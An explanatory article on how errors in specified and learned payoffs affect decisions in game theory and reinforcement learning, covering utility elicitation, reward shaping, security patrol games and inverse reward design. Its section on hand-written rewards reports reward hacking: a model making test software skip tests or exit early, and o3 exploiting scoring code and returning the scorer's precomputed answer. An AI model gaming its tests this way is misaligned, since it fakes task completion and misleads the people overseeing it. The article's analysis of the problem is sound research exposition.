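# Specified and learned payoffs: how errors in utility estimates affect decisions in games and reinforcement learning

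## What payoffs are, and which changes to them leave a decision alone

A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the person, firm or program making a decision. In decision theory, game theory and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error), the standard rational choice is the one with the highest expected payoff. Game theorists usually write the payoffs into the description of a game before solving it. Engineers who use reinforcement learning either write a rule that scores each step or fit that rule to data, such as people's judgements about which of two results is better. Payoffs are *specified* if a person or a rulebook fixes them in advance, and *learned* if someone estimates them from comparisons, behaviour or simulation.

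Specified and learned payoffs can both be wrong, but some errors do much more harm than others. Doubling every payoff in a problem changes no choice. Swapping two nearly equal payoffs can change the choice but does little harm, while overrating one bad option can do a great deal.

### Utility

A ranking of outcomes is not enough to guide choices under risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) compares a coin toss between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 with a coin toss between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, which favours the first toss. But if the numbers record only a ranking, the 5 could equally be a 10. The averages would then be 3 and 5, which favours the second toss, although the preferences have not changed.

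Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, avoided this problem by measuring preferences with lotteries. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer the traveller a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until the traveller is indifferent between the lottery and a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, the utility of Bangkok is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

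Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent has a *utility function* if its preferences meet certain conditions. The agent must be able to compare any two options, have no circular preferences, and satisfy some further principles about lotteries. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers options with higher expected numbers.

The endpoints 0 and 1 were arbitrary. If we instead assign 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff, Bangkok must get 4, and the new utilities are u' = 4u + 1. Any two utility functions for the same preferences are related by u' = a·u + b, with a positive. Utilities therefore have no natural zero or unit, much like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. They also can't be compared between people. Two travellers can give identical answers about every lottery even if one would love to go to Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it least, so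 their utilities can't determine who should get the ticket.

### Payoffs in games

In game theory, a game is a decision whose result depends on what other decision-makers do. For two players, a *payoff matrix* lists each player's utility for every combination of strategies. Each cell holds the row player's payoff, then the column player's. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) gives the example of two friends who choose separately between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert.

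| | Column: Bach | Column: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Bach** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by deviating alone. Both friends going to Bach is an equilibrium, and so is both going to Stravinsky. In a third equilibrium, each friend chooses at random. The row player will randomise only if both concerts have the same expected payoff. If the column player attends Bach with probability q, this requires 3q = 2(1 − q), so q = 2/5. The same reasoning for the column player shows that the row player attends Bach with probability 3/5. Each friend's probabilities therefore depend on the *other* friend's payoffs. In an *ε-Nash equilibrium*, each player can gain at most ε by deviating alone.

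The friends above choose at the same moment. In a *Stackelberg game*, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, observes it and responds. If the row player leads by buying a Bach ticket and showing it to the column player, the column player's best response is to choose Bach too, and the leader gets 3. The leader would get 2 by committing to Stravinsky, so with these payoffs the leader should commit to Bach.

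The numbers in a matrix like this one must already include everything the players care about. If the row player would feel guilty about dragging a friend to Bach, the 3 must already account for that guilt. Analysts also commonly assume that the payoffs are common knowledge, which is a stronger condition than everyone knowing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) has an example in which every student arrives at a class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each thinks nobody else knows. Once a student announces it aloud, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. For payoffs to be common knowledge, the same must be true of every entry in the matrix.

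LaValle (2020), in *Concerns Regarding Game Theory*, considers the need to know other players' costs one of the most basic limitations of the theory. Determining one decision-maker's costs is already hard, and in most practical settings players don't know each other's. Assigning probabilities to an opponent's payoffs helps only partly, because the opponent may be unsure about the player's payoffs and about the player's uncertainty. Some games require less knowledge. In a two-player sequential game in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge*, the predicted outcome follows if the players, Fiona and Alan, are both rational and know the game, and Fiona knows that Alan is rational and knows the game, even if Alan doesn't know the same about her.

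Players also make mistakes, and *quantal response* is the usual model of them. A player whose actions have expected payoffs u(a) chooses each with probability

P(a) = exp(λ·u(a)) / Σ_b exp(λ·u(b)).

Better actions are more likely to be chosen but never certain, and λ sets how closely choices follow payoffs. If two actions' payoffs differ by 1, the player picks the better one half the time at λ = 0, about 73% of the time at λ = 1, and about 95% of the time at λ = 3. As λ grows without limit, the probability of picking the best action approaches 1. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, every player responds in this noisy way to the noisy play of the others.

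The size of λ can only be interpreted relative to the units of payoff. Multiplying all payoffs by 5 and dividing λ by 5 leaves every probability the same. Adding a constant to all payoffs also changes nothing, because the constant cancels between numerator and denominator. But rescaling payoffs while holding λ fixed does change predicted behaviour, so a λ estimated on one payoff scale must be adjusted before it is used on another.

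### Rewards and values

The standard model for sequential decisions is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor γ. The *reward function* R(s, a, s') gives the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s and landing in s'. A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the agent is trained to find a policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards.

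The *value function* V(s) is the expected sum of future rewards from state s under a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected sum when the agent takes action a now and follows the policy afterwards. Klassen (2016), a lecture on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations* with the same title, illustrates the difference between rewards and values with a toy problem. A bicycle has four positions in a row, with a goal beyond the last. Each move forward or back earns −1, except the final step into the goal, which earns 100. With no discounting (γ = 1), the values of the four positions under the best policy are 97, 98, 99 and 100. The reward function contains only two numbers, and the values follow from those numbers and the layout of the road.

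This difference matters because people use the word "learned" for more than one thing. Someone may fit a *reward function* to data, for example by asking people which of two bicycle rides they prefer and finding numbers that agree with the answers. The result is a *reward model*, and it can misrepresent what those people want. A program may also estimate a *value function* under a fixed reward function. The bicycle program could start without an accurate value for the first position and arrive at the correct figure of 97 after many rides. Errors in that estimate are errors about consequences, and more experience can often correct them. But more riding won't correct errors in the reward model.

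Payoffs can also mean the *preferences that a trained agent ends up acting on*, which need not match the reward function used in training. For example, if every training road runs north to the goal, a program that learned to head north wherever the goal lies would perform perfectly in training, and inspecting the reward function would not reveal the fault. Finding out what such an agent pursues requires studying its choices or its internal workings. One approach is inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress how much the result depends on the assumed link between preferences and actions. One common assumption, Boltzmann rationality, has the same form as quantal response, with Q-values as the payoffs and β in place of λ.

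### Regret and robust decisions

*Regret* is the difference between the true payoff of the best available action and that of the chosen action. If the row player goes to Bach while the column player goes to Stravinsky, the row player gets 0 but would have gotten 2 by going to Stravinsky, so the regret is 2. A *robust decision* has small regret even when the payoffs used to make it are somewhat wrong.

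People often test robustness by changing the payoffs a little and checking whether the chosen action stays the same. But the stability of a choice is separate from its regret, the payoff lost by not choosing the best option. Suppose three options have true payoffs of 100, 99 and 20. Estimating the top two at 98 and 99 switches the choice, but the regret is only 1. If the estimates are instead correct except that the worst option is put at 130, the decision-maker picks that option, and the regret is 80. That choice stays the same even if every estimate shifts by 10 in the least favourable direction, since 120 still beats 110. Stability under small changes is reassuring only if the true payoffs lie within the range of changes tried.

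### Harmless changes in a game

For a single decision-maker, replacing u with u' = a·u + b, where a is positive, leaves every choice unchanged. In a simultaneous game, a player's best responses also survive a wider set of changes. All of the player's payoffs can be multiplied by a positive number, and then any amount that depends only on what the *other* players do can be added. For the row player, this amount can be a different constant for each column. In an example from *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021), a player's best responses stay the same if all her payoffs are multiplied by 5, or if she receives an extra 10 dollars whenever her opponent plays his third strategy.

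Apply this to the concerts. Suppose a patron gives the row player 10 whenever the column player attends Stravinsky.

| | Column: Bach | Column: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Bach** | 3, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Row: Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 12, 3 |

The row player now strongly prefers that the column player choose Stravinsky, but cannot influence that choice. Matching the column player is still better by 3 if the column player chooses Bach and by 2 if the column player chooses Stravinsky. The row player is willing to randomise when 3q + 10(1 − q) = 12(1 − q), which again gives q = 2/5. The game therefore still has all three equilibria.

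Marris, Gemp and Piliouras (2023) give a general proof in *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games*. They write the equilibrium conditions in terms of the gain from deviating, which for the row player is the difference between two payoffs in the same column (for the column player, the same row). A constant added to both payoffs cancels in that difference, and a scale factor s multiplies it. An ε-Nash equilibrium of the old game is therefore an sε-Nash equilibrium of the new one, so "within 0.1 of equilibrium" is meaningful only if the payoff unit is specified. In a 2×2 game, the two constants and the scale remove three of each player's four numbers, so two quantities, rather than all eight payoffs, determine the equilibria.

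The column constant can change the row player's decision when the row player moves first. In the original game, the leader should commit to Bach, which brings 3, rather than Stravinsky, which brings 2. With the patron's money, Stravinsky brings 12 and Bach still brings 3, so the leader switches. The leader can influence the follower's choice, so a payment tied to that choice affects which strategy the leader should commit to. The only changes to the leader's payoffs that are sure to leave the decision alone are therefore multiplying them all by the same positive number and adding the same constant to all of them. The follower's payoffs can also take a separate constant for each of the leader's strategies. Payoffs estimated for a simultaneous game may be wrong for a Stackelberg game, because errors in the column constants would not have affected decisions in the simultaneous game.

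Changes that preserve only the order of the payoffs can also alter the equilibria. For example, squaring the row player's payoffs turns 3 and 2 into 9 and 4. Both equilibria in which the players attend the same concert remain, but the column player's probability of choosing Bach in the mixed equilibrium falls from 2/5 to 4/13. Tewolde proves that an entry-by-entry transformation preserves the Nash equilibria of *every* game only if it multiplies each player's payoffs by a positive constant and adds constants that depend only on the opponents' strategies.

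In a particular game, far more changes than that can leave the decision alone. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Marris and colleagues give, two prisoners each get −2 if both stay silent and −5 if both confess, while a lone confessor gets 0 and the other gets −9. Confessing is better by 2 against a silent partner and by 4 against a confessing one. Any change to the payoffs that keeps those two differences positive for both prisoners does not change the equilibrium.

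### Harmless changes to a reward function

Engineers often add rewards to guide a program towards a distant goal. This practice, called *reward shaping*, can go badly wrong. Suppose 3 is added to the reward for every forward move in Klassen's bicycle problem. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back still earns −1, so each forward-and-back loop earns a net reward of 1. Without discounting, looping forever earns more than collecting the 100. Klassen recounts that Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm met the same fault in a 1998 bicycle simulation. They had rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal without penalising it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

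The remedy is to charge for moving away as much as one pays for moving closer. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and add to each transition the shaping reward

F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this *potential-based shaping* leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Klassen gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal 9. The reward is then 2 for a step forward and −4 for a step back, so a loop of one step each way totals −2, as it did without shaping. Shaping adds 9 in total to every route from the first position to the goal, whatever its length.

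The proof takes a few lines. The optimal Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation, which equates the worth of an action with the expected immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best next action:

Q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s') + γ max_a' Q(s', a') ].

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s') inside the expectation:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max_a' ( Q(s', a') − Φ(s') ) ].

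This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q − Φ in place of Q. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in state s, subtracting it doesn't change which action is best. Like the column constant in a game, the potential shifts all the chooser's options by an equal amount. Mahajan (2025) points out in the course notes *Reward Shaping* that the gap between any policy's value and the optimal value also stays the same. Shaping therefore preserves regret as well as the optimal policy, so a nearly optimal policy for the shaped problem is also nearly optimal for the original one.

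The values can change a great deal. In the bicycle problem, shaping changes the values of the four positions from 97, 98, 99 and 100 to 106, 104, 102 and 100. This reverses their order, but the right move is still forward everywhere.

Shaping can greatly shorten training. If Φ equals the optimal value function, every optimal value in the shaped problem is zero, so little remains to learn. That function is unknown at the start, so *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the agent's current value estimate as the potential. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as an unshaped learner with the potential added to its initial Q-values. A fixed potential thus acts as an initial estimate of the values and doesn't change which policies are optimal.

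Adding a constant to every reward in an endless discounted problem raises the value of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. The best policy can change if the agent's actions affect when the problem ends. In the bicycle problem, reaching the goal ends the ride, so adding 2 to the reward for each step turns −1 into +1 and the agent does better by never arriving.

Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that without further assumptions about the decision process, any added reward that is not potential-based may make the new optimal policy suboptimal under the original reward. More changes are safe when the environment is known and fixed. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies identically in a given environment exactly when they differ by potential-based shaping, positive rescaling, and shifts of reward between possible next states that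 leave the expected reward unchanged. An example of such a shift is replacing an even chance of 10 or 0 with a certain reward of 5. If only the optimal policies must stay the same, other changes are also safe, such as making an already inferior action worse.

### Ambiguous behaviour and misleading gaps

Many sets of payoffs lead to the same choices, so choices do not identify a single set of payoffs. An observer who sees the two friends always meet at Bach learns that neither would gain by switching alone. The tables with and without the patron's 10 fit this equally well, as does a table of zeros, under which every pattern of behaviour is an equilibrium. The observer can recover only a set of candidates, the *feasible payoff set*. Noisy choices are more informative, because under quantal response the observer can infer the differences between payoffs from the choice frequencies, but only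 multiplied by the unknown λ.

More data of the same kind does not resolve the ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) considers the limit of infinite data and gives a test for when the ambiguity matters. It is harmless if any two reward functions that would generate the same data also lead to the same decision. For example, a shopper who always walks to the nearer and cheaper of two bakeries may care about distance or about price. Both explanations predict the same walk tomorrow if prices stay the same. If the bakery raises its prices above the other's, the explanations predict different walks, and no number of past walks can show which is right. Skalse and Abate similarly find that, for the standard models of behaviour, the ambiguity is harmless when the learned reward is used in the environment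 it was learned in, but they cannot guarantee this for a new environment.

The same freedom makes the raw numerical gap between two payoff tables a poor measure of error. The two concert tables differ by 10 in two cells, more than three times the largest payoff in the original, yet as simultaneous games they have identical equilibria. Conversely, two reward functions can be arbitrarily close numerically and still rank every pair of policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate construct such a pair by multiplying a reward function by a tiny factor and comparing the result with its negative. The loss from confusing the two would also be tiny in absolute terms, but it would be everything there was to gain.

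A fair comparison of payoffs first removes the differences that don't affect the decision. Marris and colleagues subtract each column's average from the row player's payoffs in that column, then divide by the overall size of what remains. In the original concert game, the subtraction turns the row player's columns (3, 0) and (0, 2) into (1.5, −1.5) and (−1, 1). It gives the same result for the patron's version, where the columns are (3, 0) and (10, 12).

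## Writing payoffs down by elicitation, expert scoring and hand-written rewards

### The standard gamble

The most direct way to obtain a utility is to ask the decision-maker for it, and the classic way of asking is the *standard gamble*, the kind of question that gave Bangkok a utility of 3/4. For sums of money, with u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, an analyst might compare €40 for certain with a lottery that pays €100 with probability p and nothing otherwise, and adjust p until the person is indifferent. If that happens at an even chance, then

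u(40) = 0.5 × u(100) + 0.5 × u(0) = 0.5.

Repeating the question with other sums traces out the whole utility function, which can differ a good deal from the amounts of money. If the payoffs were in euros, €40 would score 0.4 and a 45% chance of €100 would rank above it, but this person would choose the €40.

Health economists ask the same question about states of health, with death at 0 and full health at 1. They multiply the answer by the years a patient spends in that state to get quality-adjusted life years, which health services use to compare treatments. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment*, a 2026 study, applies the same equation to levels of life satisfaction.

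The analyst can also fix the lottery and adjust the certain sum. Economists call this *certainty equivalence*, and call the first version *probability equivalence*. Both methods must give the same utilities for someone who maximises expected utility. Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, asked the same people linked pairs of these questions in four experiments and found serious inconsistencies in every experiment. Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, describes the usual pattern. A person might equate €40 with a 60% chance of €100, but then value that same chance at €50 when asked for a certain sum. The first answer implies u(40) = 0.6 and the second implies u(50) = 0.6.

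Hershey and Schoemaker's explanation is a shift in the point of comparison. When the €40 stays fixed, people come to regard it as already theirs, and the lottery looks like a risk of losing €40 for a chance to win €60 more. Most people weigh losses more heavily than gains, so they demand a higher p. If a loss counts ℓ times as much as an equal gain, and u is the utility of €40, indifference requires

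p(1 − u) = ℓ(1 − p)u, so u = p / (p + ℓ(1 − p)).

With ℓ = 1 this reduces to u = p, the standard reading. With ℓ = 2, the answer "an even chance" implies u(40) = 1/3 instead of 1/2.

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, proposed correcting the answers for loss aversion and the distortion of probabilities. In an experiment, this removed the discrepancy between the two methods. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, compared the standard gamble with the *time trade-off*, which asks how many years in full health are worth as much as a longer period in poor health. They asked 99 students in Rotterdam to imagine falling ill at 50 with 20 years left to live, and analysed the answers of 97. For the mildest illness, the average utility was 0.75 with the standard gamble and 0.665 with the time trade-off.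 They also measured each student's loss aversion (the median ℓ was 2), distortion of probabilities and attitude to length of life. After they corrected for all three, the averages were 0.506 and 0.492, and the difference was no longer significant.

The agreement between the corrected numbers doesn't make them accurate. The official Dutch value for the same illness is 0.876, so the correction moved the students' answers further from it, although young, healthy students don't represent the Dutch public well. When Lipman and colleagues corrected with standard curves instead of each student's own measurements, a gap of about 0.1 remained. The formula also assumes that people compare everything with the certain option, but some earlier studies found people using full health instead. The choice of number matters in practice because ten years of relief from this illness is worth 2.5 quality-adjusted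 life years at a utility of 0.75, and 4.9 at 0.506.

Another remedy, proposed by McCord and de Neufville (1986) in *Lottery Equivalents*, is to compare lotteries only with other lotteries, so that no option has the special appeal of certainty. They note that the usual methods give utilities that depend on the probabilities in the questions, and that methods that base each question on the previous answer carry errors forward and can magnify them. In the example, the analyst would offer a choice between an even chance of €40 and a chance p of €100, with nothing otherwise in both cases. If the respondent is indifferent, 0.5 × u(40) = p, so p = 0.25 gives u(40) = 0.5. Their experiments supported the method.

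Sugden doubts that there is a true utility for these corrections to recover. Expected utility theory requires a person's preferences to fit some consistent ordering but doesn't specify which one. If someone prefers the €40 under one wording and the lottery under another, the theory gives no reason to call either answer the biased one. Sugden prefers to read the correction as a decision by a public authority, which needs consistent numbers and chooses a set close to what people said.

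Researchers also disagree about what causes the inconsistencies. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, asked people to value lotteries, such as a 10% chance of $25, and riskless versions, such as 10% of $25 for certain. The same anomalies appeared in both, often with equal strength, so Oprea attributes much of the behaviour to mistakes people make with complicated options. Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity Comment*, reanalysed the data and traced the similarity to the 75% of participants who had made errors on comprehension questions. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, replies that the effect persists among the other 25% when measured by the mean instead of the median. Clearer questions should reduce the anomalies if confusion causes them, but if people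 really do mind losses more than gains, correcting their answers removes something they care about.

An analyst doesn't always have to choose between methods that give different utilities. Suppose two methods put u(40) at 0.45 and 0.6. Either number favours €40 over a 30% chance of €100. The choice of method affects the decision only when the chance of €100 is between 45% and 60%.

### Expert scores for the port of Boston

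Planners of security patrols cannot elicit a terrorist's payoffs with a standard gamble, so they ask experts to score the outcomes for both sides. In April 2011 the US Coast Guard began to schedule patrols in the port of Boston with a program called PROTECT. In *PROTECT*, Shieh, An and colleagues (2012) describe it as a Stackelberg game in which the Coast Guard commits to a randomised pattern of patrols, and an attacker watches the patrols before picking a target.

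A company of risk analysts scored each target by the economic damage, injuries and deaths that an attack could cause. From these scores each target got a reward R for the defender if an attack fails and a penalty P if it succeeds. A patrol that stops an attack with probability A has a payoff of

A·R + (1 − A)·P.

For example, if R = 150, P = −50 and A = 0.5, the payoff is 50. The planners based A on how long the patrol was active at the target, since longer visits are more likely to catch an attacker. In the Boston model, the defender's payoffs ranged from −10 to 5.

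The attacker's payoffs were the same numbers with the signs reversed, from −5 to 10. This makes the game *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. An, Shieh and colleagues explain in a companion article, *PROTECT*, that the team assumed this for simplicity, as a first step. The assumption implies that attackers rank targets by damage exactly as the Coast Guard does, and that a failed attack hurts them exactly as much as it benefits the defender. Without it, the team would have had to elicit a second set of scores, although the algorithm could have handled them.

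The planners also needed a value for λ, which in the quantal response model sets how reliably the attacker picks the better target. Coast Guard experts ruled out a purely random attacker and a perfectly rational one. With the Boston payoffs, attacks were spread almost evenly over the targets at λ = 0.5 and concentrated on a single target at λ = 4, so the team took 0.5 to 4 as the plausible range. They computed the best patrols for various assumed values of λ and tested each plan against attackers from the whole range. The plan for λ = 1.5 had the highest average payoff. When two targets' payoffs differ by 1, an attacker with λ = 1.5 picks the better one about 82% of the time, compared with 62% at λ = 0.5 and 98% at λ = 4. If the payoff scale were ten times as wide, from −100 to 50, the same attacker would have a λ of 0.15.

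Shieh and colleagues ran simulations comparing PROTECT's plan with one from DOBSS, an earlier algorithm that assumes a fully rational attacker. Without noise, PROTECT's plan did better throughout the plausible range of λ. They then added three kinds of noise and averaged the results over 200 samples of each.

| Noise | Effect on PROTECT's plan | Effect on the full-rationality plan |
|---|---|---|
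| The attacker misjudges the chance that a target is guarded, by up to 0.1 or 0.2 | Defender does better | Little change, or defender does worse |
| The actual chance of guarding a target differs from the plan, by up to 0.1 or 0.2 | Defender does worse, but stays ahead of the other plan at every λ tested | Defender does worse |
| The attacker's payoffs vary around the assumed ones, with a standard deviation of 1 or 1.5 | Defender does better and stays ahead of the other plan | Defender does better |

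The result in the second row follows from how the two plans spread their patrols. A plan designed for a perfectly rational attacker makes several targets equally bad for the defender. When crews miss some patrols, at least one of those targets is likely to get less coverage than planned, and a good attacker will find it. PROTECT's plan usually has a single worst target, so randomly missed patrols are less likely to affect it.

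The apparently good result in the third row comes from a test that covered only errors in the *attacker's* payoffs. In a zero-sum game, the attacker's favourite target is also the worst one for the defender, so an attacker with different preferences will tend to choose a less harmful target. Suppose the defender would lose 2 from an attack on one target and 1 from an attack on another. A rational attacker in the zero-sum model picks the first, and noise that diverts the attack to the second reduces the defender's loss by 1. But if the analysts have underrated the second target and the defender would really lose 6 there, the diversion increases the loss by 4, and the simulation would still count it as a gain. Shieh and colleagues didn't vary the defender's payoffs, so their results provide little evidence about the effect of mistakes in the analysts' scores. Their simulated attackers also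 all followed the quantal response model, which gave the planner built on that model an advantage.

The Coast Guard's own evaluation compared patrol records from before and after the change. Human schedulers had sent out many patrols on one day of the week and few on another, and had not visited the most valuable targets consistently. Under PROTECT, the weekly drop in patrols disappeared, and the more valuable areas got more visits throughout the week. A team of mock attackers judged that deterrence had improved, and crews reported more illicit activity with no additional boats.

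These results are evidence that PROTECT made patrols less predictable and matched them to the scores, but not that the scores were right, because a program that maximises the scores will favour highly scored areas whether or not the analysts scored them well. Crews also received better guidance on how to patrol during the same period, so the increase in reports is not due to the schedules alone. The most useful check on the payoffs may have come from a user who noticed that the program kept sending patrols to one area and suspected a fault in the randomisation. The team found that the area's reward was about ten times that of the rarely visited ones. A Coast Guard officer can judge a ratio like this more easily than a single score.

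### Los Angeles airport and the zero-sum assumption

The police at Los Angeles International Airport had been using a similar program, ARMOR, since August 2007. It chooses which inbound roads get checkpoints and which terminals get dog patrols. Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010), in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*, explain that experts supplied separate payoffs for the attacker, because even an attacker who gets caught may value the publicity. The experts could also describe several types of attacker, each with its own payoffs and probability, such as 20% for a well-funded group and 80% for an amateur.

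Their sample payoffs for one target show how much the attacker's payoffs matter, even when the defender's stay the same. The defender, here the police, gets 5 if the target is guarded and −20 if it isn't, while the attacker gets −10 and 30. If the police guard the target with probability c, the attacker expects 30 − 40c from an attack. If staying at home is worth 0 to the attacker, the police need c = 0.75 to make an attack not worth trying. Had they assumed a zero-sum game, the attacker's payoffs would have been −5 and 20, and the answer would have been c = 0.8, which is close. But if publicity raises the attacker's value of getting caught from −10 to 0, the attacker expects 30 − 30c, and the police have to guard the target all the time.

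ARMOR's field evidence has the same limits as PROTECT's. Checkpoints found 30 drug offences in 2008, compared with 4 in the 15 months before ARMOR, but the number of checkpoints had also varied. In simulations, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule earned an average payoff of 1.11, while six teams assigned uniformly at random earned −1.47. The simulations calculated both averages from the expert payoffs that ARMOR had optimised. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues explain in *Security Applications* that better evidence is hard to get because security forces keep their data secret, withholding the best available protection from a control group would be unethical, and nobody can hold the number of planned attacks constant.

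They also describe the elicitation as very labour-intensive. For IRIS, a related program that assigns air marshals to flights, a one-week test with 2,571 flights and four payoffs per flight would have required 10,284 numbers. The designers instead asked for values for general attributes of flights and computed the payoffs from those, which reduced the number of entries to 114. This saves labour and makes the scores consistent, but a mistake in one entry now affects every flight with that attribute instead of a single flight.

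### Hand-written rewards

Engineers who write a reward function also score outcomes, but they can't list them all. Instead, they write a rule and rely on it to give sensible scores in situations they haven't imagined. A reinforcement-learning agent searches for whatever scores highest, so it tends to find cases where the rule gives high scores to behavior the engineers didn't intend.

The best-known example is an agent that researchers at OpenAI trained in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. They used the game's points as the reward, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress towards the finish. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe the result in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats, went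 the wrong way and did not finish the race, but it still scored about 20% more on average than human players.

Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle also went round in circles, but its reward added a faulty bonus to a sound goal. The boat race's reward left out the goal itself and used points instead, which had been a good stand-in for racing as long as the players were people who wanted to win.

Written scores still fail in this way with much more capable systems. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI describe training a language model on programming tasks with a reward for passing automatic tests. The model learned to end the program before all the tests had run, which still earned credit, and to make the test software skip tests. Both tricks became common across many tasks before the engineers fixed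 the loopholes.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found similar behaviour outside training. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), it reports that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring code in about 30% of runs on a set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% of runs on a broader set of software tasks. METR thinks this is probably because o3 could read the full scoring code in the research tasks. In one research task, which asked for a faster program, o3 found the correct answer that the scorer had already computed and returned it. A more precise rule would have blocked this trick, but each fix covers only the loopholes that someone has noticed.

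### The written reward as evidence

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed a more general defence in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). The agent treats the written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted rather than as the goal itself. The key assumption is that designers choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments they have in mind. The written reward is therefore informative about those environments but may mean little elsewhere.

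In their model, a reward is a set of weights on features of the world, such as the number of steps on grass or on a path. Let w be the intended weights and v the written ones. An agent that optimises v in the training environment produces certain average amounts of each feature, φ(v). The designer's true payoff from having written v is then w·φ(v), each amount multiplied by its intended weight and summed. Designers usually write good rewards but sometimes slip, so the probability of writing v is proportional to exp(β·w·φ(v)), the same form as quantal response. Bayes' rule turns this around:

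P(w | v) ∝ P(w) × exp(β·w·φ(v)) / Z(w).

P(w) is the agent's initial belief about the intention. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β·w·φ(v')) over every reward v' that the designer could have written. Computing Z(w) exactly would require solving the training problem once for each possible reward, so the researchers approximated it.

Suppose a designer tests a robot on maps of grass and paths, using a reward that happens to treat lava like any other ground. The training maps contain no lava, so rewards that differ only in their weight on lava lead to the same behaviour there, and the formula leaves the agent's belief about lava unchanged. Reaching the goal adds 20 and each ordinary step subtracts 1. A new map offers a route of 6 steps, 2 of them on lava, and a dry route of 10 steps. Under the reward as written, the short route scores 14 and the dry route 10. But the designer may have intended each step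 on lava to subtract 20, in which case the short route scores 20 − 4 − 40 = −24 and the dry route still scores 10. An agent that plans for the worst plausible intention takes the dry route. If lava turns out to be harmless, it scores 4 less than it would have on the short route.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on small grid maps with lava that the designer had not foreseen. Agents that took the reward literally often crossed the lava, while agents that used inverse reward design did so much less often. The advantage remained when the agents had to infer the terrain from noisy observations. The method has two weaknesses that matter more in larger problems than in these toy ones. The agent can be uncertain only about the value of features it represents, so a robot whose sensors don't distinguish lava from gravel will cross lava as readily as gravel. Planning for the worst case also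 makes the agent avoid everything new, including shortcuts its designer would have wanted it to take.

### Whether every goal can be written as a reward

The boat race had an obvious better reward, such as one for finishing quickly, but some goals may have no correct reward. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, by contrast, holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal.

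David Abel, Will Dabney and colleagues showed by counterexample in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that a reward depending only on the current state and action cannot always make exactly the acceptable policies optimal. Suppose a robot alternates between two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and must press the same colour in both. Any reward gives each button in each room some total value. If red-red and blue-blue are both optimal and worth 10 each, the four buttons together are worth 20. The two mixed policies use the same four buttons, so their values also add up to 20, and at least one of them must be worth 10 or more. No reward can therefore make both matching policies better than both mixed ones. Abel and colleagues also gave efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward for a given task or establish that none exists.

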